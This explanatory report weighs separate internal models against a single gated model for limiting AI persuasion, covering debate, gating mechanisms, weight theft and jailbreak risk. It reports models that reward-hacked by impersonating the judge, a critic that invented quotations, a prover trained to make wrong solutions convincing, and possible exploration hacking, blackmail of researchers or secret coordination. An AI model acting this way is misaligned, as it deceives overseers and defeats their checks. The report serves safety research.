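# Separate internal models or one gated model for strong AI persuasion

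## The two designs and why a developer would choose between them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become very good at persuasion, which means trying to change what someone believes through argument, emotional appeal or appeal to authority. A company that builds such a model may want its own staff to have the full ability, chiefly for debate, a method of checking AI systems, while giving the public a model that persuades less. Two designs would allow this. With separate weights, the company keeps the strong persuader as an internal model and offers the public a different, limited one. With a gated single model, everyone uses the same model, and a password, key or server setting controls who gets its full persuasive strength.

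A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Developers begin with pre-training on a very large dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows and needs far less computing power. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A checkpoint is a file containing one saved set of weights, and anyone with a copy can run it and fine-tune it again.

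A prompt is the text a model processes to produce a reply. It usually opens with standing instructions from the developer, called the system prompt. Changing the prompt changes the reply but not the weights. So a developer can put the difference between its public and internal persuasion systems in the weights, in the prompt, or somewhere in between.

### How strong the persuaders are

To measure persuasion, researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them then talk with a persuader while a control group does not, and everyone rates the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion between the two groups after the conversation. If the people who talked with the persuader end at an average of 60 and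 the control group ends at 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. The same effect could come from a small change in everyone's opinion or a large change in a few people's.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI persuasion now exceeds skilled human persuasion. The paper reports four experiments, with designs and analyses publicly registered in advance, covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, not counting the persuaders. In three of the experiments, an AI model or a human argued by text chat for one of ten positions on British policy, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any class of human persuader did.

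| Human persuaders | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters, four of them world champions, had strong reasons to try. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for donations to the charity Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

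The AI's lead seems to come mostly from how many claims it makes. It made roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate.

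Most of the effect of a single conversation with a persuasive chatbot fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and by then neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on donations. But people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and it is not yet known whether the effects of those conversations add up.

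The persuaders were general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed by a system prompt to supply information. They had no special training in persuasion for the experiments. This is the most awkward detail for a developer that wants a less persuasive public model, because it has to remove an ability from the kind of model it already sells, which is harder than not adding one. The speed result suggests one crude limit, which is to make replies short and slow. That would make the product worse at nearly everything else, and anyone who held the weights could switch the limit off.

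### Why a developer would keep the ability

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum contest, and a human judge picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge, who may not have considered any of this, now has to assess one small fact instead of everything that bears on the choice between Alaska and Bali. The method relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

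If Bob had not known about the expedited service, he would have lost despite having the better answer. A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that path is good evidence about the whole tree only when both debaters choose strong replies at each step. A judge therefore needs capable arguers on both sides, and a developer that made all its models worse at arguing would make debate a less useful tool for itself.

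*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly on their own, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and 88% after a debate. When the researchers made the AI systems more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing from a lone adviser.

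That split is a problem for the developer because the same skill that helps a judge decide between two matched debaters can mislead a user who hears only one side. A public chatbot usually advises alone, with no opponent to answer it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to chatbots, since Khan and colleagues assigned their adviser the wrong answer half the time.

Newer evidence that debate helps judges is stronger for humans than for AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology and recorded the judges' prior beliefs. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain. The experiment supports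 debate in general, but all the debaters were copies of one off-the-shelf model, so it doesn't show how much extra persuasive strength would add. Developers have also begun to train models with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model in both debating roles, with a weaker AI model as the judge.

### The range of designs

The simplest arrangement is two full checkpoints. The developer trains a limited model for the public and a strong persuader for itself, and never connects the strong one to a public service. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, describe separate deployments as existing practice for restricted abilities generally, and they object to the overhead of serving several variants. *Locket* (2025), a paper on selling access to model features one by one, objects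 that N lockable features require 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 separate models, or seven for three features and 1,023 for ten. That is a problem for a company with many lockable features, but a developer that restricts only persuasion needs two checkpoints.

A hybrid shares one base model and keeps only a small extra part in-house. That part can be an adapter (a small set of added weights stored in its own file), a larger added module, or a reward model, which scores candidate replies. For their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model from 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the persuader wrote at least 12 candidates, and the participant received the one with the highest score. Khan and colleagues similarly made their debaters more persuasive by having another model choose among drafts. A developer can restrict access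 to the extra part without changing the base model, but that withholds only the persuasiveness the part adds. The base model keeps its ordinary persuasiveness, which exceeded that of champion debaters in the 2026 experiments.

It also matters whether the small part adds the ability or removes it. The adapters in *Locket* make a model refuse requests for a locked feature, so someone who obtained the base model without the adapter would have the feature unlocked. If the adapter instead supplies the extra persuasive strength, someone who steals only the base model doesn't get that strength.

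A parameter gate uses a single set of weights and changes which of them take part in the computation, or how they are arranged. In the version by El Feghali and colleagues, a secret key is a list of swaps between parts of the network, covering about 5% of its parameters. The model runs in its public arrangement until the key is applied, which rearranges the same parameters into a model with additional abilities. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a different mechanism, which limits the internal computations that may run for a given request and leaves the base weights unchanged. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, extend that mechanism to many users by giving each one a profile. The developer's servers identify the user making the request and set the gate to match their profile.

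These gates differ in whether they are meant to withstand theft of the model's weights. El Feghali and colleagues designed their key for models whose weights anyone may download. Vanagas and colleagues claim protection only against people who send inputs and read outputs, because someone with the weights can retrain the model to bypass the gate.

With an input gate, the developer trains the model to argue at full strength only when the prompt contains a password or assigns it a role such as debater. This costs little to serve, but El Feghali and colleagues point out that worked examples or a little fine-tuning can often bring out the locked behaviour without the password. A system prompt that only tells the model to hold back is weaker still, since users can get the model to ignore its instructions.

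The method for authorizing users of the strong persuader is a separate choice from the gate itself. One option is a password, which works for anyone who knows it. Another is a trusted flag, a signal that the developer's servers set, for instance from the user's account, and that nothing a user types can change. The flag can open a parameter gate, load an adapter or send a request to a different checkpoint.

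Filters fall outside this range because a filter is a separate program that blocks certain inputs or outputs and leaves the model as capable as before. Vanagas and colleagues distinguish hiding an ability from removing it by examining the model's internal state. If that state still contains the answer but the output does not, the safeguard has only hidden the ability. Persuasion is also a poor target for filtering because the most persuasive conversations in the 2026 experiments were dense with checkable claims, as are good answers to ordinary questions.

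### What the designs have to withstand

The choice between the designs depends on theft, jailbreaks, cost and drift. Theft matters because of what someone could do with a stolen copy of the weights. Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, and they matter most when the public uses the same model that does the strong persuasion. Having two models may double the cost of training, serving or safety testing. Drift is the tendency of two variants to become less alike as each receives its own updates, until the developer can no longer learn much about one by testing the other.

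The adversaries differ in their access. An outside user has query access, so they can send inputs and read outputs. A weight thief has the model file and can run, probe and retrain the model without going through the developer's server. An insider works for the developer and may know the password, be able to set the flag, or have permission to use the internal persuader. Insiders deserve more attention here than they would for most restricted abilities, because Hackenburg and colleagues warn that highly persuasive AI could give leverage to the companies that build and control it, and every design above leaves the strongest persuader with those companies.

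No published study has compared these designs for persuasion. The closest experiments restricted other capabilities in small models. El Feghali and colleagues used models of 180 million and 650 million parameters and restricted access to a new language, the ability to follow instructions and 400 invented biographies. These stood in for sensitive abilities that models of that size lack. Vanagas and colleagues gated knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in models of 1.7 billion parameters. These results may not carry over to persuasion. Knowledge of Spanish is fairly separate from the rest of what a model knows, and a test can show whether the public version has it. Persuasive strength seems to draw on the same broad knowledge and fluency that make a public model useful, so it may be hard to gate one without restricting the other.

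## A model of what each design exposes

Expected harm is the chance of each bad event multiplied by how bad it would be, added up over all the events. It puts theft and jailbreaks on one scale. One unit is the harm from one adversary gaining full strength, meaning a persuader as strong as the developer's internal one. A 5% chance of that counts as 5% of a unit, and an adversary who gets half the strength counts as half a unit. The calculation uses six quantities, and every value in the table is invented.

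| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| t<sub>i</sub> | Chance that someone steals the internal persuader's weights | 1% |
| t<sub>p</sub> | Chance that someone steals the limited public model's weights | 4% |
| t<sub>g</sub> | Chance that someone steals the gated single model's weights | 4% |
| ρ | Share of full strength that a thief regains by retraining the stolen public weights | 0.8 |
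| j | Chance of a successful jailbreak | 10% |
| r | Share of full strength that a jailbroken public model reaches | 0.3 |

The two designs then cost:

Separate weights: t<sub>i</sub> + t<sub>p</sub>·ρ + j·r

Gated single model: t<sub>g</sub> + j

With separate weights, a thief who takes the strong model's file gets its full persuasive ability, and one who takes the public model's file can rebuild part of it. A jailbreaker can reach only the public model. With a single gated model, either theft or a jailbreak can expose the full ability. A thief can usually remove the gate because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, many safeguards sit in the weights themselves, where whoever holds the file can strip them out. For the same reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats weight security as a defence for all the other safeguards.

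Real values are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that resistance to jailbreaks varies greatly between companies and subjects, so j has no single value.

With the invented values, the expected harm is 1% + 3.2% + 3% = 7.2% for separate weights and 4% + 10% = 14% for the gated single model. Separation roughly halves the expected harm, but all of that advantage comes from jailbreaks. On theft alone, separate weights are slightly worse, at 4.2% compared with 4.0%.

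The break-even on theft is easy to derive. The designs tie when t<sub>i</sub> + t<sub>p</sub>·ρ = t<sub>g</sub>. The public model and the gated model would run on the same kind of servers, so assume that thieves are equally likely to get either, which makes t<sub>g</sub> equal to t<sub>p</sub>. Rearranging gives

ρ = 1 − t<sub>i</sub>/t<sub>p</sub> = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Separation increases the risk from theft if thieves can regain more than 75% of full strength by retraining the public model's weights. The internal checkpoint adds one percentage point of risk. If thieves can regain 80% of full strength (ρ = 0.8), weakening the public model reduces the risk by only 0.8 points.

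### Which input decides the result

Subtracting one total from the other, still with t<sub>g</sub> equal to t<sub>p</sub>, shows where the gap comes from. The gated model's extra harm is

[t<sub>p</sub>(1 − ρ) − t<sub>i</sub>] + j(1 − r).

The theft bracket is −0.2 points and the jailbreak term is +7.0. The next table shows the value of each input at which the two designs tie, with the others held fixed.

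| Input changed | Starting value | Value at which the designs tie |
|---|---|---|
| t<sub>i</sub> | 1% | 7.8% |
| t<sub>p</sub> alone | 4% | 12.5% |
| t<sub>g</sub> alone | 4% | None: even at zero, the gated model costs 10% |
| t<sub>p</sub> and t<sub>g</sub> together | 4% | None |
| ρ | 0.8 | None: even at 1, separate weights cost 8% |
| j | 10% | About 0.3% |
| r | 0.3 | 0.98 |

So theft barely matters at these values, and the answer depends on j and r. The value of r is more doubtful. Suppose that strength means persuasive effect. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, off-the-shelf AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. 30% of that is about 4 points, less than randomly chosen crowd workers managed. If the internal persuader is no stronger than those models, r = 0.3 means that the public chatbot is less persuasive than an ordinary person even after a jailbreak, which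 would be strange. If post-training raised the internal persuader to 20 points (also an invented figure) and a jailbroken public model reached 13, r would be 0.65 and the figure for separate weights would be 10.7%.

The worst case for separation is ρ = r = 1, where users can jailbreak the public model to full strength and thieves can retrain it to full strength. Exposure is then 15% with separate weights and 14% with one gated model, and the developer has a second file to guard. Separation helps only if the public model is weaker and stays weaker under attack, which experiments on adding and removing persuasive ability could test.

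The calculation also assumes that harm rises linearly with strength. If harm instead rises with the square of strength, because the strongest persuaders do disproportionate damage, the total harm from separate weights is about 4.5%. Their harm from theft is 3.6%, compared with 4.0% for the single gated model. The opposite assumption is equally defensible: a persuader at 80% of full strength could do nearly as much damage as the original, which would make a stolen public model almost as harmful as a stolen internal one.

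A more serious simplification is that one theft counts the same as one jailbreak. A jailbreaker still works through the developer's servers, where staff can notice the conversations, close the account and fix the hole. A thief has no such supervision. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights, put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a thief with the weights would not need much money to use them. Let w be the number of jailbreaks that do as much harm as one theft. The designs tie when

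j(1 − r) = w(t<sub>i</sub> + t<sub>p</sub>·ρ − t<sub>g</sub>),

which gives w = 7.0/0.2 = 35. If a theft is more than 35 times as bad as a jailbreak, the gated single model wins. This is where ρ starts to matter. Below ρ = 0.75, separation wins on theft as well, and no value of w can reverse the result.

The nearest published figures for judging whether 35 is high concern cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. It then applies a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a public API (the interface that outside customers' programs use), 2 for open weights, between 0.45 and 0.60 for a public API with safety filters, and roughly zero for internal use. If a theft is like releasing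 the weights openly and a broken gate is like offering the strong persuader on a public API, w is about 2, far below 35. This is a loose reading of numbers that Anterola and colleagues describe as uncited priors, and a theft that gives a government a lasting propaganda tool could be much worse than it suggests.

The formula also overstates the exposure from a good gate, because it assumes that every successful jailbreak opens the gate. That is reasonable for a password or a role prompt, but not for a trusted flag that no user's text can change. Let x be the chance that an outsider opens the gate, and assume that other jailbreaks of the locked model reach strength r, as they would with a separate public model. The gated design's exposure is then t<sub>g</sub> + x + (j − x)r. With a perfect gate that is 7.0%, slightly better than the 7.2% for separate weights, and the designs tie when x is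 about 0.3%. A weak gate therefore accounts for half of the original 14%. If the gate is strong enough, the choice between the designs depends on the risk of theft.

### What the formulas leave out

**Correlated thefts.** Adding t<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>p</sub>·ρ treats the two thefts as separate harms, which is right if different adversaries commit them. But an intruder who takes both files has one full-strength persuader and gains nothing from the weaker copy. If b is the chance that the same adversary takes both, the expected harm from theft with separate weights is t<sub>i</sub> + ρ(t<sub>p</sub> − b). This equals the gated model's figure when a quarter of the thefts of the internal file also include the public one. If all of them do, the figure is 3.4% for separate weights and 4.0% for the gated model.

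Correlation helps separation only while t<sub>i</sub> stays at 1%. If both files sit in the same storage behind the same administrator accounts, one break-in exposes both, and t<sub>i</sub> rises towards 4%. At 4%, the designs are equal on theft if every thief takes both files, and separation is clearly worse if different thieves take one each. Anterola and colleagues face the same problem with cyberattacks, because stolen login details can be the first step of a later ransomware attack. They recommend replacing the simple sum with an attack tree, a diagram of how one break-in leads to another.

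**Insiders.** An employee with permission to use the strong persuader can misuse it without stealing or jailbreaking it. If the same people have permission under both designs, this risk adds equally to both totals and doesn't affect the comparison. It does affect the comparison if the staff who run the public service can also set the trusted flag. RAND was particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or legal departments bypass the normal controls in an emergency. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. A developer can ease that conflict by giving debate researchers an interface that runs the persuader without letting them copy it.

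**Stolen passwords and keys.** If a gated model uses a password, its total must also include the chance that the password leaks. If that chance is 2%, which is an invented figure, the gated model's total rises from 14% to 16%. Even 16% may be too low, because many adversaries could use a single leaked password, and a developer that has trained the password into the weights has to retrain the model to change it.

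The secret key designed by El Feghali and colleagues changes the theft term instead. A thief without the key has to retrain the model to rebuild the locked abilities. If retraining recovers 80% of full strength, the theft term for the gated model is 3.2%, lower than the 4.2% for separate weights. The benefit disappears if the thief also gets the key, and any server that runs the strong mode needs both the weights and the key.

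**The number of servers.** A public model runs on many machines, often in several places, while a small internal team may need only a few. Suppose each site holding a copy has an independent 0.1% chance of having it stolen. Ten sites then give a theft risk of about 1%, and 41 sites give about 4%. Those are the values of t<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>p</sub> in the worked example, so the break-even on theft is roughly one minus the ratio of internal sites to public sites. If the developer kept the persuader at a single site, separation would be safer against theft unless thieves could regain more than about 97% of full strength.

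Real sites are not independent, since they run the same software and one flaw can expose them all. The number of internal sites may also not stay small, because a developer that uses debate throughout its training runs needs the persuader on its training machines, and there may be many of them.

### Least privilege and the second target

The principle of least privilege, from computer security, favours fewer copies. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined it as giving every program and every user only the access needed for the job. For example, an airline reservation clerk doesn't need to print the passenger list, so the booking system shouldn't allow it. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses an access right.

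A single gated model can satisfy this principle for users, since members of the public get the limited mode and debate researchers get the strong one. But it doesn't satisfy the principle for machines, because every public server holds a strong persuader, even though a server doesn't need one to answer homework questions. Gates that limit the computation available to each request, as in *No More, No Less*, still leave the full weights on the server. Separate weights apply the principle to machines too, so an attacker who breaks into a public server gets at most a persuader of strength ρ. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies similar reasoning to research secrets and recommends limiting the places where a complete secret can be found.

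Fewer machines are also easier to isolate. To protect against the most capable states, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) puts development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connection, and keeps the systems that handle the weights in enclosures that each occupy a single facility. A public chatbot can't run this way because the public has to reach it. RAND made an exception for serving models to the public in its top security level and called for more research on how to protect models in use. The greater isolation possible for an internal model is the best reason to expect t<sub>i</sub> to be lower than t<sub>p</sub>.

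Better security for public servers may narrow the gap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs to stop an attacker from quickly smuggling the weights out inside them. The aim is to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. If such measures halved t<sub>p</sub> and t<sub>g</sub> to 2% and left t<sub>i</sub> at 1%, the break-even value of ρ would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Both designs would be safer, but the risk of theft would be a weaker reason to separate the models.

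The counter-argument is that a second valuable checkpoint gives thieves a second target. If an internal file is known to be the company's best persuader, a thief knows exactly what to take. A second checkpoint may also lead to more copies than the developer intends. RAND lists backups, leftover training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies among the ways that weights escape the main defences, and cites Uber, where attackers got user data from backups in a less secure system. Saltzer and Schroeder also give this side some support. They advise keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, and they present all their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

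The formula already accounts for this objection through t<sub>i</sub>, so the dispute is over whether 1% is realistic. If stray copies raised it to 3%, exposure from theft would be 6.2% with separate weights and 4.0% with a gated single model, but overall exposure would be 9.2% with separate weights and 14% with the gated model. A gated single model also leaves stray copies, and each finished copy contains the full-strength persuader.

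When an adapter adds the extra strength, a thief needs both the adapter and the base model to get the full persuader. If thieves had an independent 3% chance of taking the adapter and a 4% chance of taking the base, they would get both only 0.12% of the time. The expected loss from theft would be about 3.2%, nearly all of it from thieves who take only the base and retrain it. But RAND says the size of frontier models, which can reach terabytes, makes copying them easier to notice, and a small adapter lacks that protection. The machines that run the debates also have to hold the adapter and the base together, so a thief who breaks into one of them gets the full persuader.

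## Whether debate needs the strong persuader and the supervised model to share weights

A developer can keep its strong persuader separate from the supervised model only if debate still works when the two have different weights. In the original proposal, and in the main experiment on training with debate, one model argues both sides. If debate requires this, the supervised model is itself the strong persuader, and a developer that wants to sell it has to gate its persuasive ability or train it out afterwards.

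When one model argues both sides, the debaters share weights, are equally strong, and train against each other. Two separate models could also be equally strong and train against each other. Most of the evidence for debate supports equal strength or joint training, but doesn't show whether the debaters have to share weights.

### Why one model would argue both sides

Irving and colleagues recommend self-play, which means training a model against a copy of itself, because debate relies on a fair match. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same weights for both keeps them equally strong throughout training. It also sets the difficulty automatically, since the model starts against another beginner and faces a stronger opponent as it improves.

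A copy also has the same knowledge, so if Alice's weights contain a fact that refutes her argument, Bob's do too. Irving and colleagues suggest also giving each debater the other's activations, the numbers the network computed while producing its earlier statements. They argue that this would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute in terms a judge can follow. This suits a shared network best, because one network can't readily use another's activations without extra training. But a copy also has the same gaps, and if the weights contain a false belief, neither debater is likely to challenge it.

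The mathematical theory of debate doesn't depend on shared weights. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast procedure H that accepts or rejects what it reads. In a debate with one argument and one reply, Alice can establish a claim q if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that some argument x of hers convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob makes. Longer debates add more alternating choices. With enough turns, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof needs each player to find its best move, and two networks could do that as well as one.

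Self-play can also fail in a way that separate checkpoints might fix. Both copies might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. Irving and colleagues mention one remedy, a pool of opponents made up of checkpoints from different stages of training. Even a self-play system may therefore need several sets of weights.

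### The safety argument covers a pair of debaters

A better reason to keep the debaters together comes from the argument that a developer would make for the trained model. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs has four key claims:

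1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different policy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in the setting where the company uses the system.

In this sketch, the agent consists of both players during training. That follows from the first two claims, because an equilibrium is a property of a pair. Alice has a reason to be honest only if Bob can catch her when she isn't, so we can't use the argument to show that she is honest without also describing Bob. But the claims don't require the pair to be one network. In the debate format that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, the players even have different jobs, with Alice breaking a claim into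 smaller ones and Bob estimating how probable each one is.

The sketch also includes a second copy of the system, called the oracle, which discusses research plans with staff and can't run code. It needs its own argument, whose first three claims would be nearly the same as the agent's, apart from any fine-tuning after the debate training and how often the company updates the copy. The fourth would differ because the agent works in an offline data centre that the company resets after each run, while the oracle can affect the world only through what it tells people. The oracle's argument therefore has to address the risks that it persuades or blackmails researchers, that it gives misleading advice and that staff rely on it too much. A further argument has to show that the two copies can't secretly coordinate.

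A public chatbot is much more like the oracle than the agent, except that it talks to the public instead of a few monitored employees. So even if debate training made a model honest inside the company, the developer would still need a separate argument about persuasion before releasing a copy. If the developer first trained out some of the model's persuasive ability, the released model would no longer be the one that reached the equilibrium, and the developer would have to support the first two claims again.

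The third claim links the two models most closely. Under the sketch, debates assess every answer and action while the system is in use, and the company regularly retrains the system on the results. A public model supervised this way would need a strong debater running alongside it for as long as it was on sale. That debater could run on an internal server, but the public model would keep learning from the debates.

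One of the proposed tests requires separate weights. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. They suggest testing for this by training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. The test can't be run if Alice and Bob share weights, because every update to Bob would also change Alice. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines, mainly because no one knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

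### What happened when one model trained in both roles

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a way to train a model. They used reinforcement learning, which has a model produce many answers and then adjusts its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. When another AI model scores the answers, the model in training often learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

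The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the competition-style maths problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model played Alice, who solved a problem, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model then played Bob, using a different prompt, and criticised the solution. The judge read both texts and gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Each training batch contained examples of both roles, all of which updated the same weights. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on the true answers.

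| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The gain was only two points, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak as training continued. The baseline's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to fool the judge. It inserted comments in which it pretended to be the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. A developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so debate's stable accuracy makes it more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

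The critic, Bob, also exploited the judge. In early runs, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and keeping its replies under 50 words, Bob began to bluff. He invented quotations, accused Alice of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals. These tactics easily swayed the judge. In runs that let Alice reply, she used similar tactics, but her solutions still improved, so the rebuttal was useful despite the ugly behaviour.

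This setup uses role gating within one set of weights. One prompt produces a solver, and another produces a critic that was rewarded in training for persuading a judge. If the developer released these weights, the public would get both roles, and only an input gate would restrict access to the critic. The critic's habits could also leak into ordinary use.

The wording of the prompt had little effect on the behavior the models learned in training. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Both versions became equally adversarial because both earned their reward by beating her. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem. A developer therefore can't keep a debate-trained critic from becoming adversarial by giving it a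 milder prompt.

None of this shows that sharing weights helped. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues replaced Bob with a frozen critic, and the results were similar to the baseline or worse. They concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. But the frozen critic had separate weights and was not trained, so either difference could explain the result. A run in which a critic with its own weights trains alongside Alice would help separate these explanations, but they report no such run. They say that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning when they share weights, and that separate weights would double the memory needed.

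### A skilled deceiver in the same file

An earlier experiment at OpenAI used a prompt to put a model in a more dangerous role. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to write solutions that people could check easily. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems. A verifier, in the main runs about a thousandth of its size, scored how convincing each solution was. They prompted the prover to be "helpful" half the time, when the aim was a correct and convincing solution, and "sneaky" the other half, when the aim was a wrong but convincing one.

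In the version that worked best, the reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role. Let c be +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and let h be +1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role. Then

reward = c · h · V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise.

For a fairly convincing solution with V′ = 0.5, the rewards are:

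| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sneaky | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A solution that is less convincing than average gets −1 whether it is right or wrong. So in the helpful role, the model can score lower for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose to prioritize convincingness because training worked better that way.

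The trained model is good at deceiving because half of its training rewarded it for making false solutions believable. In this sneaky role, its early solutions were full of obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound but had a subtle flaw, such as a sentence wrongly translated into an equation, and the verifier scored them as highly as correct solutions. People given 45 seconds per solution also caught fewer of the later errors, though that test was a pilot with some design flaws. Meanwhile, the model became more accurate in its helpful role, and people found its helpful solutions easier to judge. Both roles use the same model with different prompts, so anyone who releases the helpful model also releases its ability to deceive.

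Debate doesn't reward deception this openly. In the version by Irving and colleagues, both players choose what to argue, they may choose the same answer, and neither is assigned to fool the judge. Irving and colleagues concede that training for maximum convincingness sounds dangerous, but their attempts at a gentler rule seemed to make things worse. To reward both debaters for honesty, the developer would need a way to recognise it, and without one the debaters could agree on the same lie. Bob's invented quotations in the DeepMind experiment suggest that debaters can learn to deceive in an ordinary contest too when the judge is weak enough.

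Kirchner and colleagues also saw signs that the roles interfered with each other. The helpful prover's performance dropped at the end of each round of training, perhaps because it shared weights with the sneaky one. To test the verifier more fairly, they trained sneaky-only provers with their own weights. These generally needed more steps to fool verifiers from later rounds than those from earlier ones, so the verifiers had become more robust. A developer could therefore keep a deceiver in a separate file and still use it to test a checker.

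### Separating the solver from the explainer

Training the helpful prover to write solutions that were easy to check made it less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and a second to explain the solution.

Kim and Lee (2026) used two separate models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, and lost reward if it changed the solver's answer. On new problems, it kept the answer 99.8% of the time. The two models together scored 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single prover trained in the older way.

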